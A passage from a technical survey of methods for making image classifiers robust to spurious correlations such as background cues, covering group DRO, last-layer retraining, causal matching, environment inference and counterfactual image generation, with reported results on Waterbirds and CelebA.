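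A person, not this system, decides which variables the scene contains (seven, say) and supplies their values for the training images. In the cow problem, that person would label the background in each photograph, which requires already knowing that the background could mislead the classifier.

### The features of a pretrained network

Large pretrained networks turn pixels into a few hundred or a few thousand features, which are better candidates for selection than pixels. Each feature is the same function of every image, so it always represents the same quantity. It can also respond to a wing wherever one appears. The remaining question is whether core and spurious content end up in different features.

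Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, examined this question on Waterbirds. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on their features. Using outlines of the birds, they measured how strongly each feature depended on pixels inside the bird compared with pixels in the background. They then kept the features that depended most on the bird.

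The results for ResNet-50, a standard network with 2,048 features, are:

| Input to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features | 60.2% |
| The 100 features that depend most on the bird | 67.7% |
| 300 features chosen the same way after random mixing | 55.8% |
| The "label" part of a learned recombination | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions within that part | 81.7% |
| All features, with balanced backgrounds in training | 82.9% |

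Selecting features improved the results, but randomly mixing them first removed the benefit. So the network's own features partly separate bird from background, which pixels do not. But for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, selecting features this way made the results worse, probably because most of its features respond to both bird and background.

The recombination in the fourth row works much better. It uses a linear autoencoder, a network that computes weighted sums of the features and reconstructs the features from them. Darbinyan and colleagues divided these sums into three parts. The first is trained to predict the bird, the second is trained to predict the background, and the third holds the remaining information needed for reconstruction. A penalty keeps the first two parts independent of each other. If bird and background were correlated during training, this penalty would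 also remove information about the bird, so the team repeated images from the rare groups to eliminate the correlation.

This is the two-pixel example in a real network. Bird and background overlap in the individual features, so choosing a subset of features can't fully separate them, but the right weighted sums nearly can. A classifier can therefore perform poorly even when its features are good. *HSFM* (2026) similarly attributes the failure largely to the decision rule on top of the features, which is why retraining only the last layer can help.

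However, the recombination requires knowing the background of every training image, so it can only separate a cue that someone has already named. ICP could in principle look for unknown cues by comparing environments, but 2,048 features still have more than 10⁶¹⁶ subsets, and the mixing would make many useful subsets fail its invariance test.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing without labels. It replaces a network's activations with a much longer list of features, of which only a small share are active for any one input. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

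x ≈ f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + ... + b,

where each n is a fixed direction, each f shows how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognizable thing, such as water or blond hair.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. The autoencoders turned 768 activations into 49,152 features. To remove the background cue from Waterbirds, they found the features that were more active on average for one kind of background than for the other, set them to zero and then used CLIP to classify the birds as usual.

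The best result raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, or 14 more birds classified correctly out of 642. Under a looser rule that allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to four points, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6%. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex and blond hair was treated as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% under the strict rule and to 86.7% under the looser one. Setting CLIP's original activations to zero in the same way helped under the strict rule only in one layer on CelebA, by about one point.

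Sparse features separate the cue better than the original activations do, but not well enough to solve the problem on Waterbirds. The method also requires background labels to decide which features to remove. The layers that gave the best results were earlier in the network for Waterbirds than for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out content such as a background may be best separated in early layers, before it mixes with other features, and localized content such as blond hair in later layers.

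Waterbirds is not a suitable test for every network. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds measure from its evaluation of sparse autoencoders because the three networks it used, including DINOv2, did not seem to pick up the background cue.

Sparse autoencoders can also learn shortcuts, so sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that a feature stands for one stable thing in the world. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) addressed this for language models by hiding parts of the input during training. For one small model, this made individual features about two percentage points more accurate at predicting labels and improved or preserved scores on a test of removing spurious correlations.

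### Choosing among good variables

Even if the variables are recovered perfectly, we still have to choose which ones to use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. Between the training population and a new one, the causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps the same relation to the disease.

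A predictor based only on the causes has an error of 1 in the new population, and adding the stable symptom reduces it to 1/2. Both predictors are invariant, so their errors don't depend on t, the size of the shift. A predictor that uses all four variables has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so it does better than both unless t is above about 1.2.

A few labelled examples from the new population can show which predictor to use. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that the number needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates. If the errors of two predictors differ by 0.01, choosing between them takes about ten times as many examples as if they differed by 0.1, and no method can reliably avoid this increase.

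## What can group labels and matched images add?

Researchers can train the network on groups of related images without naming the latent variables the images share. Two photographs may show the same person, for example, or two cows may both be standing on sand. Grouping images takes less work than labelling every variable in a scene, and some groups form automatically when a camera takes several pictures of one thing.

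### Two photographs of the same person

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model of core and style features, described earlier, has one more variable, the identity of the object:

core = k₁(class, identity)

style = k₂(class, identity, noise) + Δ

image = k₃(core, style)

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are fixed functions, and Δ stands for outside influences such as lighting or a different camera. The core features depend only on class and identity, so two photographs of the same person wearing glasses have the same core features. If a network gives the two photographs different scores, the difference must come from style, and we don't need to know which style feature caused it.

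Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen turn this into a conditional variance penalty. They sort the training images into m sets, each containing the images with one class and one identity, and minimize

average loss + λ · (1/m) · Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)².

The inner sum runs over the nⱼ images in set j, f is the network's score before it becomes a probability, and f̄ⱼ is the average score in the set. An image without a partner forms its own set and adds nothing to the sum.

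Suppose a network scores faces as 2 × glasses − 0.1 × quality, where glasses is 0 or 1 and quality measures how sharp the image is. Two photographs of one person in glasses have qualities of 20 and 40, so their scores are 0 and −2, with a variance of 1. Setting the weight on quality to zero removes this variance and therefore the penalty on it. The weight on glasses doesn't contribute to the penalty because both photographs show glasses.

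In the main experiment, the task was to detect whether the person in a CelebA photograph was wearing glasses. The researchers lowered the quality of the photographs with glasses by compressing them, which people can barely notice. The training set had 20,000 images, including 5,000 grouped photographs of people in glasses. One test set kept the link between glasses and low quality, and the other reversed it. The table shows error rates.

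| Training | Link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 65% |
| With the penalty | 13% | 28% |

The penalty more than halves the error when the link is reversed, but the network makes more mistakes when the link holds, because it loses a cue that worked there. The two error rates still differ, so the network still relies on quality to some extent. Photographs of one person differ in pose, lighting and much else, so quality is only one of many things the penalty has to suppress. When the researchers instead paired each photograph with a copy of itself at another compression level, the error on the reversed test set fell to 13%. The same copies did not help ordinary training, because glasses were linked with low quality in the copies too.

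Very few matched pairs can be enough if the images in each pair differ in the spurious feature. In a task with drawings of stick figures, where children moved more than adults, 50 pairs among 20,000 images cut the error from 41% to 9% on data with the correlation reversed. Knowing which images show the same person also matters. When the task was to tell men from women and glasses were the spurious feature, penalizing the variance within each class without regard to identity did not help on reversed data.

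Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove a guarantee for logistic regression when style affects the pixels linearly. With enough data and a large enough λ, the penalized classifier approaches the best possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large changes in style. The guarantee requires at least as many grouped images as style variables. IRM has a similar threshold for the number of environments, but extra photographs are much easier to get than extra environments such as countries.

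The images in a pair have to differ in the cue, however. If a single wildlife camera takes every picture of a particular coyote, all of them have the same background, and the penalty does not reduce the network's reliance on that background.

### Matching across environments

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, match images of the same object across environments. They begin with an example of what goes wrong when a method only makes the features of each class look alike everywhere. Let c be a core feature, with a positive label whenever c is at least 0. The data contain two measurements,

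x₁ = c + a

x₂ = a,

where a is a disturbance that is 1 in the first environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test environment. Among positive examples, c is spread evenly from 1 to 3 in the first environment and from 0 to 2 in the second. The disturbance cancels this difference, so x₁ runs from 2 to 4 in both. Among negative examples, x₁ runs from −1 to 1 in both. It therefore has the same distribution within each class, and a cut-off of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly.

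In the test environment, x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 among positive examples and exceeds 1.5 in only a quarter of them, so accuracy falls to 62.5%. The right feature is x₁ − x₂, which equals c, but its distribution within each class differs between the training environments, so a strict within-class comparison would reject it.

Matching avoids this, because two images of one object should have the same core features even if the environments contain different kinds of objects. Mahajan and colleagues minimize

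Σ (loss in environment e) + λ · Σ distance(Φ(x), Φ(x′)),

where the second sum runs over matched images x and x′ from different environments, and Φ is the network's representation.

Most datasets do not record which images show the same object, so the researchers also developed a method that guesses the matches, MatchDG:

1. Pair each image with a random image of the same class from another environment.
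2. Train a representation that brings paired images together and pushes images of different classes apart.
3. Every few passes through the data, pair each image again with its nearest neighbour of the same class from another environment.
4. Use the final pairs in the formula above to train the classifier.

They tested it on rotated handwritten digits, treating each angle as an environment. The true matches are known because every angle uses the same original digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 0° and 90°, which are outside the range of training angles.

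| Method | Trained on 30° and 45° | Trained on five angles from 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.7 | 93.0 |
| IRM | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Random matches within each class | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| MatchDG | 69.7 | 95.1 |
| True matches | 80.4 | 96.0 |

Only 29% of the pairs that MatchDG found in the digit data were exactly right, but learned matches still gave about half the benefit of true matches in the harder setting. Unlike the IRM penalty, the matching penalty does not vanish once a network has memorized its training data, because the network can classify two matched images correctly and still represent them differently.

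The results on chest X-rays were mixed. Mahajan and colleagues combined three collections, trained on two at a time to detect pneumonia, and shifted every healthy training image downwards to create a spurious cue. Depending on which collection they left out, MatchDG's accuracy on it was 58.2%, 59.0% or 53.2%, compared with 55.1%, 60.9% and 53.4% for ERM. Adding known matches, made by altering copies of the images, raised MatchDG's figures to 64.3%, 60.6% and 57.6%, but the second was still no better than ERM's. MatchDG guesses its other matches on the assumption that any two images of the same class have more similar core features than images of different classes. That is doubtful for pneumonia, where a mild case may look more like a healthy lung than like a severe case.

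### Training for the worst group

Group labels give less detail than matches. They record only each training image's group, such as "cow on sand". Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large networks, uses them to look for the weights θ that minimize

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

This resembles Arjovsky and colleagues' goal of minimizing the worst-case loss over every possible environment, but here the worst case can be measured because it covers only mixtures of groups in the training data.

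Training gives each group a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. Each step multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. The table shows one update with invented losses, equal starting weights of 0.25 and η = 0.5.

| Group | Share of training images | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
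|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.36 |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.28 |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 |

Cows on sand would have a weight of only 0.05 in ordinary training, but here they have 0.36. If the network then improves on them until their loss is 0.4, and the other losses stay the same, the next update gives the largest weight to camels on grass. (In practice the algorithm works from a small batch of images at each step, not from exact group averages.)

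Large networks can defeat this procedure by memorizing the training images. Every group then has almost no loss, so the worst group's loss is as low as the average and the weights make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this either by penalizing large weights in the network up to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in per cent:

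| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The restrictions hurt ERM because a network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and the average loss rises least if those come from the rare groups. Group DRO shifts the errors to the common groups instead.

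Small groups are still easier to memorize than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search of the settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Sampling every group equally often reached 88.0% and 83.3%. Most of the gain over ERM therefore comes from giving the rare groups more weight, and the changing weights add less. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA compared with ERM.

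### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network is trained, on the assumption that ordinary training learns the wrong features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ordinary networks often learn the core features as well as the spurious ones, but give the core features too little weight in the last layer.

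They trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

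The training images for the network in the last row included no waterbirds on land, but with the background removed, it recognized birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so some of this ability may have come from pretraining.

The researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit above a harder picture, like those Shah and colleagues used. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier trained on the network's representation could detect the harder feature almost as well as possible. When the digit always matched and the harder picture was a car or truck, the new classifier no longer worked well. A few exceptions to the spurious correlation seem to be enough for a network to learn the core feature, even if the network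 hardly uses it.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and discard its last layer.
2. Take held-out images with group labels, keep all those from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Fit a new last layer to these images, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times with different draws, and average the resulting weights.

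In the balanced images, each background appears in half of the images of each class, so the background alone no longer predicts the class. Held-out images work much better than training images, probably because the network has already fitted the training images closely.

Retraining only a classifier's last layer on held-out images with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. The method needs group labels only for the held-out images, and fitting one layer takes minutes.

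A retrained last layer can only reweight features the network already computes. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard one followed shape in only 21% of such images. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

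Group labels can also help without any retraining. Some classifiers give a set of possible labels for each image, meant to include the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. A threshold on the scores decides how many labels go into the set. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found that with one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group. Separate thresholds for each group closed most of this gap, regardless of the training method. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, and therefore more informative, but only with separate thresholds. Changing the threshold does not make a model better at recognizing a cow on sand, but it can reflect the model's uncertainty by adding labels to the set.

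### When group labels run out

All these uses of group labels require someone to know the cue in advance. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also points out that a rare group may have too few images to represent its variety, and that every additional cue divides the groups again. With two classes, one yes-or-no cue makes four groups and five cues make 64. If a second, unrelated cue in Waterbirds also matched the label 95% of the time, only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would also lack the second cue.

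Tiny groups also make it hard to choose between versions of a model. In some experiments in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, had only two images from each rare group. The measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the resulting choices were unreliable, according to the study.

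### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

A classifier that relies on grass will tend to misclassify cows on sand and camels on grass, so its mistakes help identify the rare groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use these mistakes to avoid labelling the groups in the training data. They train a network briefly with ERM and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second network on all the images, with many copies of the misclassified ones.

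On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data, which implies that the first network misclassified about 260 images. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group reduced worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the choice of images within a group hardly mattered. The method therefore works by changing the balance between groups, much as equal sampling does.

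Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. But these figures still depend on group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the settings, including how long to train the first network, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with labeled groups. They also report results for settings chosen by average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with two related methods for comparison. Learning from Failure trains its two networks side by side, and CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the fraction of images the network currently fits worst.

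| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods do worse than empirical risk minimization (ERM) tuned with those labels. Tuning for average performance typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights. If the first network trains too long, it also fits the rare images, and its mistakes can no longer be used to identify the groups.

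Just Train Twice can work with few group labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Someone still has to know which cue to label, so *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes the method as supervised by validation groups, along with last-layer retraining and environment inference, which is described below.

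A first network's mistakes can also come from wrong labels. If someone mislabels a cow as a camel, a good classifier's correct prediction counts as a mistake, and Just Train Twice then gives the bad label extra weight. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), even Waterbirds contains mislabelled images.

Methods can also infer groups from signals other than a network's mistakes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tries to find the rare images by measuring how sensitive a fully trained network is to changes in each image. Retraining with the groups inferred this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method flagged about twice as many images as the rare groups contain, but giving extra weight to the common images among them did little harm. The result comes from a single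 run on one dataset.

### Guessing the environments

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) use a first network to create environments for IRM or group DRO. They freeze this network and search for the split of the training images into two environments that maximizes its IRMv1 penalty. Then they train a new network on those environments.

Suppose the first network uses only the background. Creager and colleagues prove, for yes-or-no features, that the most revealing division puts the images whose background matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. One environment contains cows on grass and camels on sand, and the other contains cows on sand and camels on grass. The link between background and label reverses between the two, so IRM strongly discourages relying on the background.

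This contrast is much larger than the one between two countries where grass indicates a cow 80% and 90% of the time. On Colored MNIST, IRM did better with inferred environments than with the ones its designers provided. On Waterbirds, inferred environments improved worst-group accuracy by 18% compared with ERM.

The method depends on the first network having learned a spurious cue. If it had learned shape instead, and shape only partly predicted the label, the same search would separate the images where shape matches the label from those where it doesn't. Shape would then appear unstable, and IRM would discard it. If the network uses both the cue and the object, as on Waterbirds, the inferred environments may still help, but the proof no longer applies. The training data alone isn't enough to determine which of the two the first network relied on, so someone has to make that judgment.

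### Using the spurious feature after all

The methods so far try to make a classifier ignore the spurious feature. But a feature whose relation to the label changes can still be useful if we know that relation in the new environment. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that reversed the colour rule would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one that used shape.

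Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn the new relation from unlabelled images. A classifier based on stable features guesses the labels in the new environment. A second classifier learns to predict those guesses from the unstable features, and a formula then corrects for the mistakes in the guesses. If Ŷ is the guess and U the unstable feature, the corrected probability of label 1 is

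P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct guesses among images whose true labels are 0 and 1.

If guesses from shape are right 75% of the time for both labels, and 10% of red digits in the test environment have label 1, the guesses give label 1 to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30% of red digits. Applying the formula to this figure gives the true rate, (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, without any test labels. Estimating the accuracies ε₀ and ε₁ doesn't require labels either if the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate, because its confidence then shows how often it is right.

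When both labels are equally common, the method combines the two predictions by multiplying their odds. For a red digit whose shape suggests label 1, the odds of label 1 are 3 to 1 from shape and 1 to 9 from colour. Multiplying them gives 1 to 3, so the classifier predicts 0.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that with enough unlabelled images, this method approaches the best possible classifier for the new environment under three conditions. The stable features must have the same relation to the label as in training. They must also help predict the label in the new environment, though guesses based on them need only be slightly better than chance. Finally, stable and unstable features must be independent of each other among images with the same label.

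That last condition can easily fail in photographs. If brown cows are harder to recognize on sand than on grass, more of the guesses on sand will be wrong, and a single correction won't work for all backgrounds. The first condition can also fail, for example when the class balance changes.

On Colored MNIST, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, close to the 90% that the best use of colour allows. On simulated data that violated the independence condition, it reached 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. Eastwood and colleagues could not fully explain why it did so well despite the violation. On PACS, the collection of pictures in four styles, adapting to the unlabelled images improved accuracy by about two to three points for each style left out of training. On a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

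The guesses have to come from a classifier that is already stable. In another simulation, ERM relied on the unstable feature and reached only 9.9% accuracy in the test environment. Training it on its own guesses left its accuracy at 9.9%, while the method of Eastwood and colleagues, which used an IRM penalty to find the stable features, reached 89.2%.

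## Can the images be edited or described so that the cue drops out?

Researchers can use group labels and matched images to make better use of the few training photographs that go against a spurious correlation, such as photographs of cows on sand. They can also cut out the background, edit pictures to create more of these exceptions, or turn each picture into a list of named properties and drop the misleading ones. All of these methods rely on a person, an image generator or a language model for information about meaning that the pixels don't contain.

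### Recombining shapes and backgrounds

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. A program separates every animal from its background and then makes 1,000 new images by pairing animals and backgrounds at random.

| | Grass, before | Sand, before | Grass, after | Sand, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

Before editing, 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow. Afterwards only half do, so the background no longer predicts the label, while the animal still determines it. Training on the original and edited pictures together only weakens the correlation, because 70% of all the pictures with grass then show a cow.

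Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator that makes such images. One network draws a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. A second fills the picture with the object's texture t, and a third draws a background b. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

image = m × t + (1 − m) × b

During training, all three networks receive the same class, and the combined image has to resemble one that an existing generator, BigGAN, makes for that class. Extra losses keep each network to its own task. For example, the texture network has to match patches from inside the object, and the background network has to produce images in which another network detects no prominent object. After training, each network receives its own random class, so the combined image may show an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry.

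Sauer and Geiger first tried this on three sets of handwritten digits. In training, the colours or textures predicted the digit at least 90% of the time, and in testing they were random. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
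| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary generated images barely helped, so the gain comes from the recombination and not from more data. However, the comparison with IRM is uneven because Sauer and Geiger built into their method the assumption that shape determines the label, while IRM had to learn this from the environments.

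One network was trained on equal numbers of real and recombined ImageNet images. It had separate outputs for the class of the shape, the texture and the background, and averaged them for its final answer. When shape and texture conflicted, the shape output followed the shape in 55% of images, compared with 21% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

They also used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes in which objects appear on new backgrounds. Classifiers are more accurate when the background comes from the object's own class than when it is random, and the recombined images reduced this gap from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of the reduction came from a drop in accuracy on same-class backgrounds, from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%.

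The method requires someone to decide that images consist of a shape, a texture and a background, and that the shape is the core feature, but nobody has to name specific cues such as grass or sand. Recombining the three parts then breaks every correlation between them, including ones nobody noticed. It doesn't break correlations within a part. If all the training cows wear bells, the shape network may learn to draw cows with bells. Sauer and Geiger also point out that medical images often have no clear foreground to separate.

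### Editing photographs on instruction

Newer image editors, many of them diffusion models, can change a real photograph according to a written instruction. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses one to create the missing combinations and also automates the search for the cue. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, lists keywords for each training image. For each class, the method excludes the class name and considers the other keywords that make the class more likely. It picks the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class.

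BiasEdit selects features by their mutual information with the class, which doesn't distinguish a spurious feature from a core one. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and "sand" applies to 90% of the camel pictures and 10% of the cow pictures. Its mutual information with the class is 0.531 bits. If "hump" applies to 95% of the camel pictures and none of the cow pictures, it has 0.855 bits, so the method would pick the hump and have the image editor remove it from the camels. A comparison between countries could show that the hump's relation to the label is more stable, but BiasEdit uses a single dataset.

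Seo and colleagues' method adds two copies of every training image, one with the cue changed and one with the class changed. In one of their test datasets, the class is a person's age and the cue is sex. If that dataset contained only 500 young women and 500 old men, and every edit worked, the new dataset would contain 500 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 500 old men. Only a third of the women would be young, so the edits would reverse the correlation, but each class would have plenty of both sexes. Reweighting couldn't achieve this because the original data would contain no young men or old women to give more weight to. Seo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods even when every training image contains the cue.

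According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), text-guided editors rely on correlations in their training data, so even a minor edit can change something else. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of an edit to hair colour that also changes the person's gender. This would defeat the purpose on CelebA, where an attempt to create a blond man would produce another blond woman. According to the same paper, faster methods often make changes that are entangled in this way or too weak to see, while methods that adjust each image step by step are slow.

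One safeguard is to check the edits before training on them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a person sees the original and edited images side by side and accepts or rejects the edit. If a mask of the core features is available, a program can do this instead by checking whether more of the change falls inside or outside the mask. Most of the paper's experiments instead use a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which nobody would have in practice.

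Image generators can also help find unsuspected cues. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) change one internal setting of a generator at a time and record which changes strongly affect a classifier's score. They then use a vision-language model to classify each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. In their examples, changing the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered a classifier's confidence that a person was wearing glasses, and sometimes changed its answer. The search covers only what the generator can vary, and one setting may alter several things at once.

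### Borrowing patches from other images

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, recombine images inside the classifier instead of making new pictures. Transportability concerns which relations carry over from one environment to another. In their causal graph, the image influences the label because people label finished photographs. Hidden concepts such as "wing" influence both the image and the label. Only the process that produces the images differs between environments.

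They show that the probability of a label y given an image x then changes between environments, but P(y | do(x)), the probability when someone sets the image by intervention, does not. Images and labels alone are not enough to calculate it, so they add three assumptions:

1. Each image consists of core factors and spurious factors, and people label it by the core ones.
2. A pretrained network's representation r keeps all the information about the core factors.
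3. A second network, given r from one image and small patches from another image x′, takes the core factors from r and the spurious ones from the patches.

Under these assumptions, averaging the second network's predictions P(y | r, x′) over many images x′ gives P(y | do(x)). The patches keep colours and textures but lose the overall shape. During training, the patches come from images of the same class, and during testing they come from random training images.

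Suppose the network gives a landbird a 10% chance of being a waterbird when the patches show land and a 60% chance when they show water. If half the borrowed patches show land and half show water, the average is 35%, so the network predicts "landbird" wherever the bird stands.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 52.0% to 77.9%, about the same as group DRO. A version that used patches from one image instead of averaging over many reached 71.6%, so most of the gain came from how the network was trained. On a ten-class task with coloured digits, accuracy on the shifted test data rose from 8.3% to 51.4%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 99.5% to 82.9%. On ImageNet-9 with deliberately misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.4 points, and the best network got only 29.4% right.

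The method doesn't require anyone to name the cue or label groups, but it relies on the third assumption, which is hard to check. If the cue is the layout of the whole scene, the patches don't contain it, and the network may still get it from r. If the core feature is a coat pattern that shows up in small patches, averaging may remove the pattern.

### Cutting out the object

If the cue is in the background, a more direct solution is to remove the background before classifying the image. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, do this without any new training:

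1. A segmentation network outlines every object in the image.
2. For each outline, the program paints everything else grey, crops the image to the object and enlarges it.
3. CLIP, the network that matches images with descriptions, classifies each cut-out.
4. A selection rule decides which cut-out shows the main object, and the program returns that cut-out's label.

The last step is the hard one because a photograph of a bird may also contain a boat and a tree. The researchers tried a realistic rule that picks the cut-out with the lowest average uncertainty across five versions of CLIP. For comparison, they also picked the cut-out that gave the true label the highest probability. This isn't possible in practice, but it separates errors in choosing the object from errors in recognizing it. Results are in per cent.

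| Test | Whole image | Cut-out, realistic rule | Cut-out, using the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, background images | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The last column overstates performance on Waterbirds and UrbanCars because they have only two classes. If a classifier guessed at random on five cut-outs, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time, and this rule would pick it. The realistic rule still helped on three of the four tests, greatly so on ImageNet-D, but on ImageNet-9 it did worse than using the original image.

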